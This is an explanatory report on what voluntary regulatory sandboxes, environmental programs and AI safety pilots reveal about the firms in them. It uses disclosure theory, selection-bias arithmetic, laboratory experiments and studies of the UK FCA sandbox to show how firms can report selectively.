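# What voluntary regulatory pilots and sandboxes reveal about AI developers, and what they hide

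## Sandboxes, voluntary agreements and AI safety pilots, and what they are asked to show

A regulatory sandbox is a program in which a regulator lets selected firms test a product under supervision, often with guidance or temporary relief from some rules. It is one of several arrangements through which governments learn about companies with the companies' consent. An older one is the voluntary environmental program, in which firms pledge to cut or report pollution without a legal duty to do so. The newest is the voluntary AI safety pilot, in which AI developers agree to give a regulator or outside evaluator access or information that no law requires.

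Governments rely on such arrangements for much of what they know about frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. It therefore matters whether the information they get is valid. Valid information is true of the participant and supports the conclusions readers draw from it, including any about firms that did not take part. Financial sandboxes and pollution programs are useful comparisons mainly because they are older, so researchers have had time to check what became of the participants.

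### A sandbox from application to exit

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms behave, opened the world's first regulatory sandbox in 2016. By the early 2020s more than 70 jurisdictions had one, according to Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues' *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025). A start-up needed authorisation before it could offer a financial product to anyone, but authorisation cost time and money, and the start-up could not tell whether the expense was worthwhile until it had customers. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* (2015) therefore proposed a "safe space" in which firms could try products on real customers without immediately facing all the normal regulatory consequences.

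A firm applying to the sandbox has to show that its product belongs to UK financial services, is new, would benefit consumers, needs a sandbox test and is ready for one. At first the FCA ran two groups of firms a year, each with six months for testing; since August 2021 it has taken applications all year round, according to McKee and Troullinou (2022), in *Innovation*. Each accepted firm works with a case officer, who helps it design the test and choose among several regulatory tools. In the first year, the FCA most often used restricted authorisation, a licence that covers only the volume of business in the testing plan. The FCA can also waive or modify one of its own rules, explain in writing how a rule applies to the test, or issue a letter promising no enforcement action over the test, though the letter does not protect the firm from its customers' claims.

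To protect customers, the FCA also required every firm to write an exit plan so that its test could close at any point with little harm to them, according to its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017). Further safeguards depended on the product. Many firms that moved money through digital currencies had to guarantee full refunds if funds went missing, and in most tests of automated financial advice a qualified adviser checked the output.

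After the test, the firm writes a final report, and if it wants to continue at full scale, it applies to have the restrictions lifted. The FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* now sets a deadline of three months after the test for that report. In the first two groups, 146 firms applied, the FCA accepted 50, and 41 had tested or were still testing when it published its review. The other nine did not test, some because they could not sign up the partners they needed. One firm used its exit plan because it attracted too few customers. A later FCA table, in *Information on number of sandbox applications received from 2021-2025* (2026), puts the number accepted at 55.

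Firms gain quicker and cheaper access to the market, and a contact at the regulator who will answer questions. McKee and Troullinou cite interviews by the consultancy Deloitte in which participants said acceptance had also raised their credibility with investors and customers, although the FCA had insisted that it does not pick winners. In its current guidance, the FCA warns applicants against "seeking endorsement rather than regulatory engagement", which suggests that some applicants seek endorsement.

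The regulator sees products before they reach the mass market and can press for safeguards while the design can still change. It also learns about problems it had not set out to study. During the first year, FCA staff saw banks repeatedly refuse accounts to firms in the sandbox, apparently by blanket policy, which gave the FCA a closer view of a problem that extended well beyond the sandbox.

### Three kinds of environmental program

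Mazurek's *Government-Sponsored Voluntary Programs for Firms* surveys 42 American initiatives that began after 1988, some under the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and some under trade bodies. They fall into three types, depending on who writes the terms.

In a **negotiated agreement**, a government and a firm or industry bargain over the terms. Under the EPA's Project XL, a plant could win relief from existing rules if it promised better environmental performance than those rules would deliver. The chipmaker Intel altered its process chemistry at an Arizona factory up to 35 times a year and needed approval under its air permit for each manufacturing change. It therefore bargained for a specialised permit. Because the firm received legal relief, part of the deal was legally binding, and breaching that part could bring fines.

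In a **public program**, the agency writes the terms and invites firms to accept them. Of the 33 initiatives that the EPA helped to run, 31 were purely of this type. The best known is the 33/50 program of 1991, which asked manufacturers to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. A firm joined by sending a letter and could then choose how much to cut. Most other EPA programs asked firms to sign a memorandum and set no penalty for withdrawing. A firm that fell short lost the benefits of membership, usually public recognition.

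An **industry code** is a set of standards that a trade association writes for its own members. Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's code, is the most studied example.

A small public program in Ohio illustrates what regulators and companies exchange in a voluntary program. In 2007, the state's environmental agency invited 100 of its top emitters to join the Tox-Minus Initiative (Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton, 2016, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs*). Forty-four accepted, and nine uninvited facilities also joined. Each set its own five-year goal. In return, the agency publicised their successes and offered technical help, which could include a site visit from staff outside its regulatory arm. The agency promised that nothing those visitors learned would reach its inspection or enforcement programs.

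### The AI arrangements

Four kinds of arrangement supply most of the voluntary evidence about AI developers, and public commitments are the most visible. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (Ee and O'Brien) describes the pledges on safety, security and transparency that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023. A second set followed on September 29, 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). The signatories have since agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December, but the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

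Regulators have also extended sandboxes to AI. The EU's AI Act, as adopted, gave every member state until August 2, 2026 to set up at least one. Entry is voluntary and, at least for the core activities, free for small firms. In Britain the FCA runs a "Supercharged Sandbox", which lends firms data and AI tools for experiments.

Government testing agreements examine the models themselves more closely. In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Outside risk assessments are similar, but a private body does the evaluation. The main evaluator is METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR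 says it has piloted such assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they hand over | Who decides on publication | What happens if they leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public commitments | Large AI companies (seven in 2023, six in 2026) | Promises, and later whatever evidence they choose to give | Mostly the company | No legal penalty; possible embarrassment |
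| Regulator-run sandboxes | Start-ups, larger firms and public bodies with an AI product | A testing plan, a view of the test, a report at the end | FCA practice: the regulator names firms once they start testing; other information needs the firm's consent or a legal order | FCA practice: the exit plan closes the test, and any licence stays restricted |
| Government testing agreements | Frontier developers | Models before release, often with safeguards reduced or removed | No public rule in the CAISI announcement | No public rule in the CAISI announcement |
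| Outside risk assessments | Frontier developers | Access to models, sometimes internal documents | The contract between developer and evaluator | No legal duty to continue; the contract governs the rest |

The two right-hand columns contain little information, which is itself somewhat informative. The American government finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. By November the testing center had a new name (CAISSI), and its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Outsiders therefore have trouble telling who could publish an unwelcome result and who would be willing to.

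Departures can be just as hard to see. Some pilots grant a silent exit, a participant's right to leave without its departure becoming public. A firm can also leave unnoticed without being granted that right. The FCA's public list includes firms only from the start of testing, so a firm that wins a place and then drops out before its test never appears there.

### True, complete, and true of whom

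In one test from the first year of the FCA's sandbox, a firm used a digital currency to send money from Britain to South Africa. Every transfer took less than an hour, the fastest took about two minutes, and the firm's best rates were 5% to 50% cheaper than the best alternative.

The easiest question is whether that report is true, which the transaction records would settle. It is harder to tell whether the report is complete, because the firm made the price comparison itself and a reader would want to know which competitors it chose and on which days. In tests of this kind the FCA also encountered volatile currencies, transaction fees and uncertain execution times, all of which a headline about two-minute transfers omits. A third question is whether the result holds for firms that stayed out. Some firms could not run their tests as planned because no bank would give them an account, and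 this affected payment firms and users of blockchain-type technology most. Which firms had results to show therefore depended partly on which ones a bank would serve, a filter that neither the firms nor the FCA had chosen.

The same distinctions apply to AI evaluations. Ee and O'Brien noted that the 2023 commitments did not specify whether outside experts would test a model immediately before its release or an earlier version that further training might change. An accurate finding about the earlier version might not apply to the product people use. Amazon, Microsoft and Inflection signed in 2023 but are not among the six signatories of 2026, so an audit of the six would contain no direct evidence about those three firms.

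Four terms help identify the problem. The first two refer to sources of selection bias, the error that occurs when participants differ from non-participants in ways that affect the result.

**Selection by the firm** occurs when a firm's reasons for joining a program are related to what the program measures. For example, most drivers who let an insurer track their braking expect to look careful.

**Selection by the regulator** can make a sandbox's results look good even if the sandbox does nothing to improve the firms in it. The FCA accepted about a third of applicants to its first two groups but only 13% in 2025, according to the FCA's *Innovation Insights*. Under the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria*, having a dedicated supervisor or a lot of compliance staff counts against an applicant. Of the firms that applied in 2025 to the sandbox or its sister advice service, 87% were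 start-ups with fewer than ten employees. A company like Google may not behave under observation as they do.

A **counterfactual** is what would have happened to the same firms without the program. Someone who takes a cold remedy and recovers within a week, for example, would probably have recovered by then anyway. The FCA reported that at least 40% of the firms that completed testing in its first group received investment during or after the test, but this doesn't show how many would have found investors without the program. Because nobody can observe a counterfactual, Griffiths and colleagues used similar plants outside the program as a substitute in Ohio.

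**Strategic disclosure** means choosing what to reveal, withhold or emphasize according to the effect on the audience. An advertisement for a flat, for example, may use only genuine photographs but leave out the motorway behind the building. This differs from lying because each statement is accurate and only the overall impression misleads. Omission can also be innocent. All 53 participants in the Ohio program sent in information for the first progress report, but only 42 did so for the next, and the count alone doesn't show whether the other eleven had bad news or were too busy.

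People have two opposed expectations of voluntary arrangements. The hopeful one is that volunteers give candid evidence that no mandate could obtain. A legal duty has to list in advance what a firm must report, and the firm's lawyers will answer the list, whereas a volunteer can let the evaluator look beyond any such list. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards, and Anthropic shared non-public materials with METR (2026) for an outside review of part of its risk report. The promise of confidentiality in Ohio rested on the same idea, that a plant manager will show an engineer what he would hide from an inspector.

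Sceptics expect volunteers to show only what flatters them. Griffiths and colleagues collect the motives that economists have proposed for joining environmental programs. Some are harmless, such as lowering costs or attracting greener customers. But a firm may also join to cover up behavior that has drawn bad publicity, or because it could face a binding rule if voluntary action falls short. In the latter case, it benefits from making voluntary action look sufficient. A firm with something serious to hide can also decline to join or leave the program.

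Both expectations can be right about the same pilot, because they often concern different audiences. A developer might show an evaluator its worst results because the evaluator has agreed to keep them confidential. METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude ran under non-disclosure agreements, and according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR had no right to disclose its findings outside the companies, so whatever they showed METR did not add to the public record. Similarly, in Ohio, the engineer who walked through the plant could know about a leak that state inspectors did not.

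## Models and laboratory tests of who volunteers and what they disclose

In economic theory, the sceptics' worry about flattering volunteers disappears under certain conditions, but AI developers and their audiences often fail to meet them. If an audience treats a firm's silence as bad news, all but the worst firms will disclose, because each wants to separate itself from the firms below it. Economists call this unraveling. If it held in practice, a regulator would hardly need mandates or audits, since inviting firms to publish would bring out nearly everything. Most later models of disclosure drop one of the conditions for unraveling to see what happens.

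### Unraveling

In the classic illustration, from Grossman (1981), *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, a buyer knows that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller can't lie but can be vague. If the label reads "at least six apples", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven. If there is no label, the buyer should assume the box is empty. Paul Milgrom published a version of the same argument that year.

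Suppose that firms' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that a firm's payoff is whatever quality its audience believes it has. If every firm kept quiet, the audience would assume the average, 50. Any firm above 50 would then gain by publishing its result, and a firm at 80 would gain 30 points. Once those firms have published, the silent ones lie between 0 and 50 and average 25, so every firm above 25 now wants to publish. The average of the rest falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on. In general, if all firms below some level t stay silent, silence is worth t/2, while the firm at t could get t by publishing. That firm is indifferent only if t = t/2, so t must be zero.

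Grossman deliberately chose a hard case, a seller who has no competitors and will never meet the buyer again. Only the buyer's suspicion pushes this seller to be candid, since rivalry and reputation play no part. Suspicion has this effect only if publishing is free and the audience knows that each firm knows its own quality, can check whatever a firm publishes, and draws the right conclusion from silence.

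Many claims about safety are hard to verify. A patient can look up which medical school a doctor attended, but nobody can verify the doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, so Grossman treats that claim as equivalent to saying nothing. Similarly, outsiders can check a developer's result on a specified test, but its assurance that a model is safe is more like the doctor's claim to be the best. For qualities that are too hard to verify, Grossman proposed a warranty on something observable. A carmaker can't easily prove that a car is well built, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down, and buyers should be wary of a maker that offers less than full cover.

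### Costs and missing results

The simplest way to stop the chain is to add a cost to disclosure. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu, 2015) describes Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model, in which a manager publishes a result only if it is good enough to justify that cost. For an AI developer, the cost might be the staff time an evaluation takes or the technical detail that competitors learn from the report.

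If disclosure lowers a firm's payoff by 20 points on the scale above, a firm at t gets t − 20 by publishing and t/2 by joining the silent firms below it. The two are equal when t = 40, so firms below 40 stay silent and the audience correctly credits them with an average of 20. A firm at 30, for example, gets 20 by staying silent but would get only 10 by publishing. Even though everyone is honest and rational, the audience can't tell a silent firm at 39 from one at 1.

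A second way is to let some firms have nothing to publish. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, presents this idea, from Ronald Dye's 1985 model, alongside Verrecchia's. Take 200 firms, of which 100 have tested their product and 100 have not. The audience can't tell an untested firm from one that dislikes its result. If tested firms below t stay silent, there are t of them, with an average quality of t/2, among 100 untested firms whose average is 50. The average quality of all silent firms is therefore

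(100 × 50 + t × t/2) / (100 + t).

A tested firm publishes only if its result is better than the average quality of all the firms that publish nothing. If t is the cutoff for publishing, setting this average equal to t gives t² + 200t = 10,000, so t is about 41. Of the 100 tested firms, 59 publish and 41 hide their results, which makes them look the same as the 100 untested firms. The firms that hide their results have an average quality of about 21 but are rated 41. The untested firms average 50 and are also rated 41, so the hidden failures lower their reputation.

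Having fewer untested firms makes it harder to hide. If only a tenth of firms lacked a result, the threshold would fall to 24.

| Setting | Share of firms that publish | Average quality of firms that publish | Average quality of silent firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free disclosure, every firm tested | Practically all | 50 | Close to 0 |
| Disclosure costs 20, every firm tested | 60% | 70 | 20 |
| Free disclosure, half of firms untested | 29% | 71 | 41 |
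| Free disclosure, a tenth of firms untested | 68% | 62 | 24 |

Average quality across all firms is 50 in every row. A regulator who judged the industry only by its published results would estimate about 70 if disclosure cost 20 points or if half the firms had no result, even though every published result was true. If every developer has tested and publishing is free, the regulator can infer that one declining a voluntary AI safety pilot is close to the bottom of the quality range, but if half of developers have never run the relevant test, declining is only weak evidence of low quality.

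### The incentive not to test

Requiring firms to disclose whatever results they have, an obvious remedy, also changes how much they gain from testing, which is a problem because they decide whether to test.

In the example with half of firms untested, a firm that tests will publish a result above 41 and otherwise stay silent and get 41. This gives it about 59 points on average, while a firm that doesn't test gets 41. A test is therefore worth about 17 points, and any firm that can run one for less than that will do so. If the government instead makes firms publish every result, a tested firm gets its true quality, which is 50 on average. An untested firm also gets 50, because the audience no longer suspects it of hiding a result. Testing then gains the firm nothing on average, so no firm will test if testing costs anything.

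Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, analyse a fuller version, with harm to consumers in place of quality. In their model, a test keeps some value even under a duty to disclose, because a firm that knows its risk can set a better price. But they prove that this value is always lower than under voluntary disclosure, so fewer firms test. Either rule can be better for society. A duty to disclose lets consumers avoid products that firms have found to be dangerous, and stops them from suspecting untested firms of hiding bad results. Voluntary disclosure leads more firms to test and reveal good results, so consumers buy safe products they would otherwise have wrongly avoided.

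That benefit is slightly odd for safety policy, since a regulator mostly wants to learn about bad results. In the model, firms also cannot fix what a test reveals, because they choose their level of care before they learn the risk. A developer that can fix a dangerous AI system before release has another reason to test under any disclosure rule. The model therefore probably overstates how much a duty to disclose would discourage testing where repair is cheap, and is a better guide where a bad result would mainly delay a product.

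Polinsky and Shavell doubt that regulators know enough to solve this problem by requiring thorough testing as well as disclosure. For example, American rules required bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers had to expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes, but they did not have to test longer exposure or check whether the smoke was toxic. A list of compulsory AI evaluations would have similar gaps, and developers would have less reason to run tests outside the list if they had to publish the results.

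Shavell (1994), in the earlier paper *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, was more favorable to mandates. He concluded that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to gather information, some of which is mere foreknowledge with no value to society. He favored requiring sellers to disclose, though buyers might need the freedom to keep silent. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* finds that a duty on sellers gives the ideal outcome if buyer and seller start out equally informed, but not if the seller already knows more before investigating. A frontier developer is much closer to the second case, because its staff have worked with a model for months before any formal evaluation. These theoretical models can't settle how much testing real mandates discourage, which is an empirical question.

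Polinsky and Shavell assume that a private auditor can confirm a result the firm shows it but can't confirm that the firm has no other results. They assume the state can find out, because it can compel testimony under oath and issue subpoenas. If they are right, a private evaluator in a voluntary pilot can confirm that a disclosed test is genuine but not that the developer ran no others.

### Threats from regulators and critics

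A firm may also volunteer because it expects refusing to cost more. Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli modelled this choice for pollution agreements in 1998. In their model, a regulator and a firm bargain over how much pollution the firm will cut, and if they fail to agree, the legislature may impose a rule. The firm compares the cost of the agreement with the cost of the rule multiplied by the probability that the rule passes.

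Suppose (the figures are invented) that a rule would force a firm to cut 50 tonnes of emissions at $2 million a tonne, and that it has a 40% chance of passing. Without a voluntary agreement, the firm's expected cost is $40 million. An agreement would let the firm choose its own methods, lowering the cost to $1.6 million a tonne, so it would volunteer to cut up to 25 tonnes. If the talks fail, the regulator can expect a cut of only 20 tonnes (40% of 50). Any deal between 20 and 25 tonnes therefore leaves both better off, and the exact figure depends on who bargains better. If the chance of a rule falls to 10% while the firm and its pollution stay the same, the range drops to between 5 and about 6 tonnes.

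How much a firm volunteers therefore depends partly on how likely it thinks a rule is. The six companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 may care about safety, or may have expected something worse from Congress, and their signatures alone don't show which. How firms behave under a strong threat of regulation is also a poor guide to what they will do once the threat recedes. If the rule would cover a whole industry, each firm also has some reason to let others volunteer, since their efforts might avert the rule for everyone.

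Public criticism can make firms disclose less. Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell showed how this can happen in a 2011 model of greenwash, the practice of publicising good environmental results while withholding bad ones. In their model, a campaign group may audit a firm and punish it for withholding results.

A hypothetical firm has one clean plant and one that leaks. Publishing only the clean plant's result would raise its standing by 10 points, while publishing both results would lower it by 5. If nobody checks, the firm will publish only the good result. Suppose instead that a campaign group has a 50% chance of discovering the leak, and that the scandal would take 40 points off the firm's standing if it had published only the good result. Selective publishing now loses 10 points on average, and full disclosure still loses 5. The firm does best by publishing nothing, because the public can't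 tell whether a silent firm is hiding a leak or never measured for one. The critics have prevented a misleading report, but the public has also lost accurate information about the clean plant and has learned nothing about the leak.

Lyon and Maxwell found that firms with middling reputations are the most likely to greenwash. A firm with a poor reputation loses little by admitting a failure, because people already expected it, and a firm with an excellent reputation gains little by announcing another success. They also argued that policies encouraging firms to adopt environmental management systems could make outside audits more effective. A firm with such a system probably knows about its leaks, so if it doesn't disclose any, outsiders are less likely to assume it never checked.

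Researchers can detect selective reporting when independent records exist, as they did for the American voluntary greenhouse gas registry, but it is harder to detect that a firm decided not to write a report.

### Safety warnings that rivals also read

In the models so far, silence is on average a bad sign about the firm. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) gives a reason why the silent firms might instead be the most advanced. The paper starts from Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The announcement helped defenders prepare, but it also showed competitors that Anthropic had built a model capable of finding such flaws.

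In Ding's model, a laboratory has found verifiable evidence that its AI has a dangerous capability. It can publish a warning, which leads defenders to take precautions, or it can keep quiet. A rival watches and decides whether to speed up its own research. The warning proves only the danger, but dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so the rival also takes it as a sign that the laboratory is ahead. A laboratory with a valuable lead loses most if the rival speeds up, so it has the strongest reason to keep quiet.

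Ding works through a numerical example in which 70% of the laboratories with evidence of danger are advanced. With a moderate private return to reporting, 18% of the advanced laboratories publish a warning, compared with 28% of the others. Overall, about 21% of the dangerous findings become public. The rival expects advanced laboratories to warn less often, so it puts the chance that a laboratory issuing a warning is advanced at 60% instead of 70%. It still speeds up after 61% of warnings.

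In the example, a subsidy that raises laboratories' return to reporting from 4 to 7 units lifts the reporting rates to 33% and 50%. But the rival now speeds up after every warning, so warnings, which on net had reduced the probability of an accident by 0.024 percentage points, now increase it by 0.077. The share of advanced laboratories among those that publish barely changes. A regulator who tracked only the number and technical content of the warnings would conclude that the subsidy had worked.

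Adding a confidential channel to defenders works better than relying on public warnings alone. At the original return of 4 units, it cuts the rival's response rate from 61% of public warnings to 8%. It also makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large, even though Ding assumes that confidential reports reach fewer defenders. This is a safety reason to use confidential agreements like the ones METR first worked under.

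Ding chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, and nobody has measured the real ones. He also concedes that public records can't show whether Anthropic's announcement changed any competitor's schedule. One of his results doesn't depend on the figures. If a laboratory gains nothing from warning except a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, its decision to warn implies that the precautions outweigh the added danger from the rival. This inference is weaker if the laboratory also gains publicity or legal protection by warning, or if the accident would mostly hurt other people.

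### Eight volunteers out of twenty

The models disagree about what non-volunteers are like, so it helps to ask how much a pilot can establish without a theory of why firms join. Suppose there are 20 developers and a regulator invites them all to take a safety test. Eight accept and one of the eight fails, so the failure rate among volunteers is 12.5%.

The regulator knows much less about the industry as a whole. The failure rate among all 20 developers could be anywhere from 5% (one failure), if the 12 that did not volunteer would all pass, to 65% (13 failures), if they would all fail. Testing the eight volunteers more carefully would not narrow this range.

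To get a single figure, the regulator has to make an assumption about the 12 that didn't volunteer. If they resemble the volunteers, the answer is 12.5%. If unraveling holds and all 12 stayed silent because they would fail, it is 65%. If some of them never ran the test in advance, or stayed away to protect a technical lead, the answer could be almost anywhere in the range. Each assumption is defensible for some industry, but the regulator can't tell from the pilot's data which one fits this industry.

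A small random audit helps more than its size suggests. Suppose the regulator tests four of the 12 non-volunteers, chosen at random, and two fail. The best guess is then that six of the 12 would fail. Adding the one failure among the eight volunteers gives seven out of 20, or 35%, which is almost three times the rate among volunteers.

The estimate is still very uncertain. The audit shows that at least two of the 12 fail and at least two pass, so the total lies between three and 11 failures, or 15% to 55%. A conventional 95% confidence interval is no narrower. If only two of the 12 would fail, an audit of four would still catch both about one time in 11, which is too often to rule out that possibility. An 80% interval is narrower, at 20% to 50%, but has a higher risk of error. If the regulator instead audited eight of the 12 and found four failures, the possible range would be 25% to 45%.

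All of this requires the regulator to pick the four firms at random and test every one. If two refuse, it has only two results and a new selection problem. A random audit of firms that declined to volunteer therefore generally needs legal power, or a prior agreement in which every developer accepts the chance of selection. The arithmetic also assumes that the test makes no mistakes and that the volunteers submitted the same models they sell.

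### Silence and complexity in the laboratory

Unraveling also fails if audiences are too trusting. That is hard to observe in a real market, where a firm may be silent because of cost, ignorance or some other reason that outsiders can't see. Experimenters can remove those reasons in a laboratory.

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) paired a sender with a receiver. The sender saw a secret number and could reveal or withhold it, but could not lie about it. The receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. Revealing the number was free and everyone knew that the sender had seen it, so the conditions for unraveling were nearly ideal.

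Even so, senders revealed favorable numbers and withheld unfavorable ones, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of a missing number. Senders' stated beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average, and those who expected more lenient receivers withheld more. Immediate, repeated feedback moved play towards full disclosure ("unraveling"). Receivers who learned the withheld number after each round came to treat silence as bad news.

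*Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) describes a companion experiment in which senders could not stay silent. They had to report a secret number between 1 and 10 truthfully, but could obscure it by choosing a more complicated report. A simple report showed the number itself. For a complicated one, the computer produced up to 20 positive and negative numbers that added up to the secret number, and the receiver had 60 seconds to do the sum and guess. In the main sessions, 294 participants each played 30 rounds with changing partners, sometimes as sender and sometimes as receiver. After every round, both players saw the true number, the length of the report and the guess.

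Senders used reports of five or fewer numbers less than half the time. If receivers had assumed the worst about long reports, only senders with the lowest secret number would have had a reason to use them. When the secret number was 1 or 2, more than 72% of reports contained at least 15 numbers, and most contained the full 20. When it was 9 or 10, more than 72% of reports were short, and most were a single number.

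The long reports misled receivers, who overestimated a secret 1 by about 1.2 on average and a secret 2 by about 0.9, but slightly underestimated the high numbers. A sender holding a 2 could expect to earn 71% more than if receivers had seen through the tactic. The computer guessed at random for a few receivers who ran out of time, but this explains only part of the error.

Feedback had largely fixed the problem with silence, but it helped much less with complicated reports. Receivers lost less money on these reports over the rounds, but they kept overestimating low numbers to the end. Senders also learned, and those with low numbers used long reports more often as the rounds continued.

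During the game, participants' guesses for the longest reports averaged 4.2, above the true average of 3.6. But when Jin and colleagues asked them afterwards what the average number behind those reports had been, they answered 2.5, so in the abstract they were too suspicious rather than naive. Overconfidence seems to be part of the explanation. About a third of those who took a separate arithmetic test thought they had done better than they had, and people who overrated their arithmetic also overestimated the secret numbers by more. A receiver who hurriedly adds up 20 figures and gets 7 should suspect a mistake, because senders with a 7 seldom hide it, but an overconfident receiver trusts the sum.

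This matters for mandates as much as for voluntary programs, because a firm that must report usually keeps some control over the format. Jin and colleagues point out that General Electric's 2014 annual report was 257 pages long. A developer can comply with a disclosure rule and still put its worst test result in an appendix.

How far the results apply to companies and regulators is uncertain. Most participants were undergraduates, none was older than 25, and they played for small sums in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. Some senders with low numbers reported them even though this earned them less, perhaps out of a sense of fairness, and a company with lawyers and shareholders may do that less often. A regulator has specialist staff, can take longer than the 60 seconds allowed in the game, and can ask the sender a follow-up question. In a later variant, letting receivers consult one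 another or giving the game a realistic setting made little difference to how they interpreted silence, which is some evidence that their mistake isn't just confusion about an abstract puzzle. None of these experiments measured how many AI developers hide poor results or how often regulators are fooled.

The experiments do show that unraveling can fail even when disclosure is free, everyone tells the truth and the audience knows that the sender has the information. Feedback is probably the biggest advantage the students had over regulators. They saw the true number seconds after each guess and had 30 rounds to learn from it. An agency that accepts a developer's silence, or its very long report, may wait years to find out what the developer knew, and in many cases never will.

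## Statistical studies of financial sandboxes

Researchers can look up what later happened to firms that entered a financial sandbox. British companies have to file annual reports, and commercial databases record who invested in them, whether or not they joined a sandbox. Two teams of economists used such records to study the first five cohorts of the FCA's sandbox, which began between November 2016 and April 2019. The teams disagree about whether joining helped firms raise money.

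### Comparing early entrants with later ones

Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues found in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024) that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the FCA's sandbox, and that their chance of raising any in a given quarter rose by about 50%. An earlier version, *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020), describes the data and method. The FCA had accepted 118 firms, of which 106 appeared in PitchBook, a database of investment deals. The economists removed large companies such as Lloyds and HSBC, along with firms whose records lacked basic details, and followed the remaining 56 from 2014 to mid-2019. The results therefore cover fewer than half of the entrants and probably leave out the most obscure.

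To keep the FCA's selection of firms from distorting the result, Cornelli and colleagues compared firms that had entered with firms that would enter later. At the end of 2017, for example, a firm from the June 2017 cohort was already in and a firm from the July 2018 cohort was not, although both would pass the FCA's screening in the end. In outline, their model is

funding = β × (after entry) + the firm's usual level + the quarter's usual level.

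The firm's usual level accounts for anything permanent about the firm, such as a talented founder, and the quarter's usual level for anything that affected all firms at once, such as an investment boom. β is then the change in a firm's funding after entry beyond the change among firms still waiting. The cohorts looked alike on most of the characteristics the economists checked, and early entrants had not been raising more money than later ones before they joined.

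In a second analysis, they drew about 1,400 other fintech firms at random from PitchBook and matched 54 sandbox firms to 158 of these, which were similar in age, industry, location and business status and had a chief executive of the same sex. The estimated gain in capital was again about 15%.

The two headline figures, a 50% increase in the chance of raising capital and a 15% increase in the amount raised, seem inconsistent. If firms raise money 50% more often, in rounds of the same size, they should raise about 50% more in total. The gap probably comes from how the economists handled zeros. Firms raised nothing in about 15 quarters out of 16, and zero has no logarithm, so the economists added one to every amount before taking logs. The resulting percentage depends on the unit of measurement, because a move from nothing to $1 million is a much larger jump in logs if the data are in dollars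 than if they are in millions. Other statistical methods for data with many zeros also showed a gain, but the 15% is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. The change in probability is easier to interpret. Firms had a 6.1% chance of raising capital in an average quarter, and entering the sandbox added 3.1 percentage points.

The published version also reports that entry had significant positive effects on survival and patenting. These results are useful checks, since a burst of funding might reflect only excitement. But they are not fully independent of the funding result, because a firm with more money can stay open longer even if its product is poor, and it can better afford to file patents.

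### Why investors responded

Cornelli and colleagues considered whether the sandbox had brought firms publicity, given investors a signal of quality, or made regulation cheaper and more predictable. The gains were largest for small and young firms and for venture capital deals, where investors usually know least about what they are buying. After entry, firms also attracted more first-time investors and a larger share of investors from abroad. These results fit the idea that investors took admission as a signal of quality. Firms gained less if their chief executive had a background in financial law, which suggests that the FCA's case officers supplied legal knowledge that other firms lacked.

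The economists rejected publicity as the sole explanation because they expected it to help all kinds of firm equally. This argument is weaker than the others because, as they acknowledge, an unknown start-up may gain more from publicity than a well-known one.

Funding rose almost immediately, and the effects were strongest in the first two quarters, when the six-month test would still have been running. Investors therefore seem to have responded more to the FCA's decision to admit a firm than to the test's results.

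### Stronger firms, or firms made stronger

Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, separate selection, which they call screening, from any improvement after entry, which they call momentum. They paired each sandbox firm with a randomly chosen high-growth start-up from the same industry and founding year. This gave them 46 pairs for studying company size and 38 for studying fundraising, with up to three years of data on either side of entry. Their model is roughly

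outcome = β × (ever admitted) + γ × (after entry) + controls.

Here β measures how far sandbox firms already differed from their pairs before entry (screening), and γ measures how much they changed afterwards (momentum).

Sandbox firms raised capital in 17.4% of quarters, compared with 12.8% for the firms paired with them. This gap of 4.6 percentage points does not measure the sandbox's effect, because the sandbox firms already had an advantage before they entered. They raised capital in 19.6% of quarters before entry and 16.2% afterwards. Hellmann and colleagues found no significant gain after entry in funding, assets, liabilities or staff.

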